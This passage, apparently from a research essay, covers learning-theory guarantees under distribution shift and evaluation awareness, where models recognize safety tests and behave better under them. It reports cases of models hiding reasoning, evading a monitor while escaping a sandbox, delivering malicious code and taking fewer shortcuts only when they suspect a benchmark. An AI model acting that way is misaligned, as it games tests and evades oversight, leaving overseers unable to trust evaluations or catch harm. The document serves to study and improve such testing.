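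Asking only two questions is less practical than it sounds because each answer must give the robot's entire policy. In an environment with a million states, that means about two million choices in total. The margin m also shrinks as γ approaches 1, so the tester has to decide in advance how much weight the future can have in any environment the certificate covers.

A robot that is indifferent between all states is an exception to the theorem. The proof divides by the difference between the robot's highest and lowest rewards, which is zero for this robot. The robot could happen to stay in the first environment and gamble in the second, then do anything in any other environment. The tester has to exclude this robot separately, just as the polytope excludes the zero reward.

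The strongest assumption is that the tester can build any environment. The gambles must include a real chance of the worst state. If that state is a disaster, the tester can substitute a simulation only if the system treats the simulation as real.

### Answers and actions

A reward model meets the assumptions about rationality and honesty almost automatically, because best-of-n sampling always selects the highest-scoring reply, and a reply gets the same score in testing as in use. The assumptions about features are the doubtful ones.

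The assumptions of honesty and rationality are also doubtful for a trained policy. The proofs treat every answer as true, but a system that wanted to pass could give the answers the tester hoped for. The tester also relies on rationality to predict actions in new situations from answers to questions. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, 2026) found that Anthropic's Mythos 5 frequently attacked targets even in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that doing so would harm real people. A tolerance of ε allows for a robot that makes small mistakes in pursuing its reward, but not for one whose answers and actions have different causes.

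### Declining the cases that the tests leave open

Developers can let the system decline to act wherever the remaining rivals disagree, instead of assuming that most rivals are impossible. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, showed how to do this for systems that give yes-or-no answers. Their learner receives labelled training examples and unlabelled cases from use, which an adversary can make arbitrarily different from the training examples. It returns a rule and the set of cases to which the system will apply it.

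Their algorithm first trains a rule on the labelled examples. It then searches for a second rule that agrees with the first on the training examples but often disagrees with it on the cases encountered in use. It declines every case where the two disagree, and repeats the search until it finds no more such rules.

Suppose all the labelled pairs in the worked example are type A, while 60% of the pairs in use are type B. "Prefer the correct reply" and "prefer the longer reply" both fit the labels. Whichever rule the algorithm trains first, it can find the other, because the two disagree on every type B pair. It then declines the type B pairs and answers every type A pair correctly, so nobody has to know which rule the system learned.

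With high probability,

(share of training-like cases declined) + (share of cases in use answered wrongly) ≤ about √(d/n)

where n is the number of examples and d is the VC dimension, a measure of how varied the possible rules are. The formula puts no fixed limit on how many cases the system declines in use. That share is at most the share it declines in training plus the share of cases that would have to change to turn one mix into the other. In the example the mix differs by 60%, and the system declines 60%. If use has nothing in common with training, it may decline everything.

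This assurance also requires more data. Without a shift, the error would fall in proportion to d/n. Ignoring constants and logarithms, reaching 1% error with d = 10 takes 1,000 examples without a shift and 100,000 with one. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that this slower rate is unavoidable. For a large neural network, d is at least in the billions, so the formula would require over ten trillion examples. Real networks often do much better than such worst-case formulas predict, but assurance of that better performance would need support from something other than the formula.

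The learner needs the unlabelled cases because a shift can concentrate on a single mistake. If a spammer finds one image that a filter misclassifies and sends it a million times, each copy looks normal and only the number of copies is suspicious. Goldwasser and colleagues trained a classifier on lower-case handwritten letters and tested it on a mixture of lower-case and capital letters. One version of their method, which ignores the labels when choosing what to decline, achieved high accuracy and declined mostly capitals.

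The guarantee has two limitations that matter particularly for judgments of value. It assumes that the right answer to each case is the same in training and in use, so it does not cover a change in what people want. It also weakens quickly if no available rule fits the labels perfectly. If the best rule is wrong in 1% of cases, no method can guarantee a combined rate of errors and refusals lower than on the order of 10%, the square root of 1%. Human preference labels are often much noisier than in this example. Goldwasser and colleagues also warn against using the method where the refusals would fall mainly on one group of people, such as those whose faces were rare in the training data.

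### Accepting or rejecting a whole set of cases

Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm repeatedly has to find the best-fitting rule for a set of examples, which can be infeasible even for simple kinds of rule. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, looked for guarantees that a computer can deliver in a reasonable time. Their learner also sees labelled training examples and unlabelled cases from use, but it makes one decision about all the cases in use:

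- If it accepts them, its error rate on them is at most ε, with high probability.
- If they have the same distribution as the training cases, it accepts them, with high probability.

One method finds the rules that fit the training data and checks how many cases encountered in use fall where those rules could disagree. If few do, choosing the wrong rule can affect only those cases. Another method compares the averages of features, and of products of features, in training with those in use.

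The simplest rules studied, homogeneous halfspaces, have the same form as a linear reward. Such a rule outputs yes if a weighted sum of features is positive, just as a linear reward model ranks the first of two replies higher if the weighted sum of their feature differences is positive. For these rules, the running time grows only polynomially with the number of features, but the training cases must follow a well-behaved distribution such as a bell curve. Yes/no features like correctness and length do not follow such a distribution. For some richer classes of rule, any such learner needs time that grows exponentially with the number of features, and much more time than ordinary learning needs.

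Klivans and colleagues make no assumption about which cases come up in use, but their guarantee depends on the labels. If no single rule fits both the training labels and the right answers in use, no learner can guarantee an error below the order of λ, the smallest total error that any one rule makes on the two. The learner can't detect this problem because it isn't given the right answers in use. For example, if annotators rewarded thoroughness in training but users want brevity, the cases in use may look identical to the training cases, and the learner will accept them. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) looks for a stronger guarantee where no rule fits the labels perfectly.

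The second condition is weak because a learner could satisfy it while rejecting every set of cases that differs slightly from training. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) is one of several works on tolerant learners, which must also accept small shifts.

Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, proved that an efficient method for rejecting a whole set of cases because a few are strange can be converted into an efficient method for declining only the strange ones, even though rejecting the whole set seems much cruder. The result requires no assumptions about the training distribution. When a learner rejects a set of cases, it has found a slight difference between training and use. The conversion amplifies many such differences until it can pick out the unfamiliar regions.

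Declining individual cases was already known to be as hard as a long-standing open problem in learning theory, even for halfspaces, so the equivalence also implies that rejecting whole sets is equally hard. For halfspaces, the difficulty disappears if the learner can choose inputs and ask for their labels before it sees the cases in use. Brown and colleagues' tester has a similar advantage, because a well-chosen type B pair can settle a question that any number of type A pairs would leave open.

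### Policies that know when to stop

A policy takes many actions in sequence, and an early mistake can lead it into situations that training never covered. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extended selective prediction to this setting. The learner imitates an expert. It has data on the expert's situations and actions in the training environment, but only on the situations in the new one, such as dashcam footage that shows where a car went but not how the driver steered.

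The learner chooses one policy to follow and a small group of validators, which are other policies that fit the training demonstrations equally well. It acts as long as every validator would take the same action, and stops at the first disagreement. An agent trained on CoinRun levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end could have "find the coin" and "run right" among its candidate policies. In a level with the coin elsewhere, it would stop when the two policies choose different actions instead of running past the coin.

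The group of validators can be small because of symmetry. If 100 policies are drawn at random from any collection, and one is designated the rival and the other 99 the validators, the chance that the rival departs from the chosen policy before any of the validators does is at most 1%. Goel and colleagues use this to show that suitable groups of validators exist without knowing which rival is the expert. The number of validators does not depend on the length of the task or on how many policies fit the demonstrations. The amount of data needed also doesn't grow with the number of steps, as long as the total possible cost of a run stays the same. Treating each step as a separate prediction would multiply the data needed by the square of the number of steps, which is 10,000 for a task with 100 steps.

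The learned policy rarely stops in the training environment, and in the new environment it does almost as well as the expert until it stops. This guarantee requires recordings of the same expert in the new environment, which do not exist for a task that no person has done. It also ignores any harm that occurs after the policy stops. Goel and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that pulls over in a blizzard, where stopping is safe. But a system that stops halfway through moving a hospital's records to a new database could do more harm than one that carries on.

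## Systems that can tell they are being tested

Methods that let a system decline unfamiliar cases assume that it handles a case the same way in a test as in use. A language model may not, because its input can contain signs of a test, such as inconsistent replies from a simulated tool, and these signs can affect what it does. Researchers call this effect evaluation awareness, though many use the term for merely detecting the signs.

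Under an ordinary distribution shift, testers can repair a test set by adding cases from use, such as the type B pairs in the worked example. An evaluation-aware system, however, may respond differently to the same case in a test than it did in use.

When a system behaves better in tests it recognizes, running more tests of the same kind makes the estimated failure rate more precise but does not correct it. Suppose a system misbehaves in 10% of the cases it takes for real use and never when it suspects a test. If it recognizes 99% of tests, testers will measure a failure rate of about 0.1%. They can expect 3 failures in 3,000 tests and 300 in 300,000, so the larger sample only reduces the uncertainty around 0.1%, while the rate in real use is 10%.

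Code coverage can't reveal the problem, because a network has no "if this is a test" branch to flag.

### Santos-Grueiro's theorem

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, a paper also listed as *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models*, turned the problem into a theorem. It has four ingredients:

- The evaluation regime E is a finite testing procedure, such as a benchmark. H_E is the set of interactions that testers can observe under it.
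- The signal Z is anything the system can observe that is correlated with the regime, such as the format of a prompt. It need not identify tests with certainty.
- A hypothesis θ describes how the system would behave in every possible interaction. Its policy π(a | h, z) gives the chance of action a after the history h and the signal z.
- The indistinguishability set contains every hypothesis that would produce the same test data as the true one, with the same probabilities.

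The theorem assumes that testers see behaviour only in H_E, that some hypotheses have policies that depend on the signal, and that two different hypotheses agree throughout H_E but differ outside it. Under these assumptions, no test in the regime can distinguish those two hypotheses.

The proof starts from the probability of a test record, which depends on the chances of the signal, each of the tester's inputs and each of the system's actions. The chances of the signal and the inputs don't depend on which hypothesis is true, and the chances of the actions are the same under both by assumption. Every record is therefore equally likely under either hypothesis, so no rule for reading the records can tell the hypotheses apart better than guessing.

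The proof relies almost entirely on the third assumption and never uses the second, so the theorem is a formal version of the four-step argument about familiar and unfamiliar cases. The signal is a reason to take the third assumption seriously, because responding to signs of a test is a more natural rule than grue. Testers could include every request that users will ever make and still miss the behaviour if every request in the test set came with the signal.

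Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with a simulated agent that crosses a grid containing lava. Visible guardrails surround the bridge in every test layout, but only half the time in use. One agent always avoids the lava, while another takes a risky shortcut when it sees few guardrails. In 100,000 simulated runs under test conditions, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In use, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.4%. A tester who suspected that the guardrails affected the agent's behavior could have removed them from some layouts and found the fault almost at once.

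The agent in this example takes the shortcut to save steps, but a fragile agent that couldn't find its way without guardrails would also pass the tests. The theorem applies to both, so it doesn't depend on the system intending to deceive.

Santos-Grueiro calls the result conditional rather than universal, and does not claim that testing is useless or that a model which passes must be deceptive. If something rules out policies that respond to the signal, tests may still identify the right hypothesis. To show that such policies can exist in a language model, Santos-Grueiro trained a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, to give one label when its instructions announced an evaluation and another when they announced real use. It gave the correct label on every new prompt. The training examples taught the switch directly, so the experiment does not show how often ordinary training produces one.

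### How well a system has to recognize tests

The system can only respond to the regime as far as the signal reveals it. Santos-Grueiro turns this into a limit on the difference in behaviour:

V ≤ √( 2 × I(Z; R) )

- V is the largest difference between testing and use in the probability of any kind of action.
- R is the regime, either testing or use, with each equally likely.
- I(Z; R) is the mutual information, which measures how much the signal reveals about the regime. It is 0 if the signal reveals nothing and about 0.69 if it always gives the regime away.

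A signal that correctly indicates whether a system is being tested 60% of the time has a mutual information of 0.02 nats with the true condition. A failure can then be at most 20 percentage points more common in use than in testing.

When the tests produce no failures, the density-ratio bound gives a much tighter limit. Cases fall into two groups, those that look to the system like a test and those that look like real use. If the system's signal is right 60% of the time, 40% of tests and 60% of cases in use look real, so C is 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. The table applies both limits, assuming that testing and use are otherwise alike.

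| How often the signal is right | Limit on V | C | Limit on the failure rate in use after 3,000 clean tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 2 points | 1.04 | 0.10% |
| 60% | 20 points | 1.5 | 0.15% |
| 90% | 86 points | 9 | 0.9% |
| 99% | None | 99 | 9.9% |
| 100% | None | Infinite | None |

This supports a common reply to the theorem, that the worst case arises only if the system recognizes tests reliably. A system that recognizes 90% of tests mistakes 300 of the 3,000 for real use, and its behavior on those 300 gives evidence of how it behaves in real use.

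But the reply doesn't account for a system that behaves well whenever it is unsure whether it is being tested. Suppose 5% of the cases in use carry a sign that no test carries, and the other 95% look just like tests. The system could misbehave only in that 5% and still pass any number of tests, even though it can't tell whether most cases are tests. Its failure rate in use could not exceed 5%, which is reassuring if the failure is a rude answer but not if it is a catastrophe.

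In *Plan B for Alignment*, Brazilek and Ornament (2026) use the term "deployment awareness" for the ability such a system needs, and note that nobody has measured it rigorously. They propose making real use look more like a safety test, so that the system rarely has good reason to be sure whether it is being tested.

### How often models suspect a test

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that a pre-release version of the model considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of the runs of one test. AISI's report *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

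If the model took the situation to be real in the other 4%, then only 12 of 300 clean tests would bear on real use. Those 12 would show only that the failure rate in real use is below about 22%, rather than the 1% that 300 relevant tests would support. The true number may be lower than 12, because a model can suspect a test without writing that down. The same report found that GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing out any steps, problems that would take a strong mathematics student about 40 minutes. For earlier models the figure was at most six minutes.

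Measured rates of test awareness depend heavily on how researchers look for it. In simulated cybersecurity challenges that also tested alignment, Järviniemi and colleagues found that the older Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs. When they asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test in 45% of its answers, though the question itself may have prompted some of these. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites a similar gap for Claude Opus 4.6, which correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in 2.3% of interactions.

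Anthropic's own figure for Mythos 5.2 is based on the model's internals. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that an investigator with interpretability tools examined each audit transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the interpretability readings connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. This standard is stricter than the one behind the 96%, but it does not show what the model would have chosen without that awareness. cheema complains that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of whether awareness makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

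### Whether suspicion changes what they do

In the cybersecurity challenges, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to outsiders in 60% of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 in none. The newer models also suspected an alignment test much more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether they were better aligned or better at recognizing the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about the explanation.

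A better experiment keeps the model and the task fixed and varies how strongly the model suspects it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a task designed to tempt models into cheating, and added a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the line added, Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 7% of runs, down from 34%. The previous version, Fable 5.1, did so in 53% of runs, down from 57%.

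If a real test were as easy to recognise as the task with that line, and real use resembled the task without it, the test would understate Fable 5.2's cheating by a factor of about five. But the experiment covers only one environment, which peralice chose because an earlier study had suggested that this line would be revealing. Peralice also calls the work very tentative. The line might also act as a hint that shortcuts are unwelcome, which would change a model's behaviour even if it had no view about whether it was being tested.

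A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better or worse as a result. Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other*, an essay on alignment training, contrasts two findings. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research found that reasoning about being evaluated caused a model to take fewer covert actions. In 2026 Google DeepMind researchers found that Gemini took more unethical actions when it read an artificial scenario as a puzzle or a capability challenge. GPT-6 Astra is a possible example of the second pattern. In the cybersecurity challenges it stated that its tool results were fabricated in 89% of runs, yet it tried to deliver malicious code in 32%. A test can therefore overstate misconduct if the model thinks nothing is at stake, or understate it if the model thinks somebody is judging its values.

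A model's suspicion that it is being tested does not show that it is scheming. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) altered the activations of an open model, GPT-OSS-20b, and found that pushing them towards sycophancy increased evaluation awareness about as much as pushing them towards scheming. A model that tries to give people what they expect also has a reason to notice what a researcher is looking for.

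### Making tests harder to recognize

More realistic tests give the system less information about which regime it is in, which brings C back towards 1 and makes the rule of three usable again. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) advises developers to give test environments realistic data and tool responses. But testers don't know which remaining differences a system can detect, so they can't calculate C. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of part of their investigation because it recognized simulations too often for them to trust the results.

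Other proposals reduce what the model can do with the differences. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) suggests restricting the flow of information about the regime inside the model. In *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, Cam (2026) suggests removing descriptions of specific evaluations from the training data, but admits that the case so far rests more on intuition and argument than on experiments.

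Testers can also vary the signs of testing. If a model's behavior should not depend on being tested, adding such a sign to a request should not change the model's behavior. This is a metamorphic relation, and peralice's experiment checks it. This check can reveal evaluation awareness even if nobody knows the model's failure rate in use. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, because the model may respond to some other sign or may have taken both versions for tests.

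Telling a model that it is in real use may not remove that second possibility. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) studied a planted-behaviour model that produces a particular marker when it takes a situation for a test. Telling the model that the scenario was not an evaluation almost eliminated the marker, but telling it that it was deployed had a much weaker effect. The researchers point out that a model can be deployed and under evaluation at the same time.

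### Records of actual use

A random sample of what a system does for real users has a C of 1, whether or not the system treats their requests as tests, so the rule of three applies to it directly. However, any failure in the sample has already affected a real user. The sample also contains few or none of the rare, high-stakes situations that developers worry about most, and each new version of the model needs a new sample. Replaying recorded requests to a new version doesn't avoid this, because the replay is another test.

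Someone also has to recognize the failures in the records. The UK institute ran a simulation in which models tried to escape a restricted environment while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. In the least protected version, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try.

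Monitoring can affect behaviour too. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told they were being monitored, as 凤凰网科技 also reports. If developers review only some of a system's work and the system can tell which part, the reviewed part becomes a test the system can recognize, and the rest goes unobserved.

### Readings from inside the model

Santos-Grueiro recommends adding the model's internal states to the evidence. In the theorem's terms, this enlarges what testers observe and can shrink the indistinguishability set. Testers could also count how many of their cases the model internally treated as real, which no record of outputs can show, and base their bound on those cases alone.

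Researchers can also intervene on these states by altering a model's activations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Hua and colleagues in which this weakened the model's test-aware behaviour and made its outputs more like those in use. If the method worked perfectly, an ordinary test set would again measure the model's normal behaviour, but it is hard to know when the method has worked. In the planted-behaviour model with the marker, altering activations was less effective than changing the prompt. In AuditBench, a similar alteration, meant to make models more honest, made the audits worse.

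The readings can be wrong as well. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* also cites a warning that a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, may respond to a prompt's format rather than to any recognition of a test. Tests often have a distinctive format, so such a probe could look accurate without detecting awareness. Apollo Research (2026) expects more capable models to be better at concealing their awareness. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe".

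To check a probe, researchers need cases in which they already know whether the model treated the situation as real. Models with deliberately planted behaviours can supply some of these cases, though a planted switch between test and real-world behaviour may differ from any that ordinary training produces.
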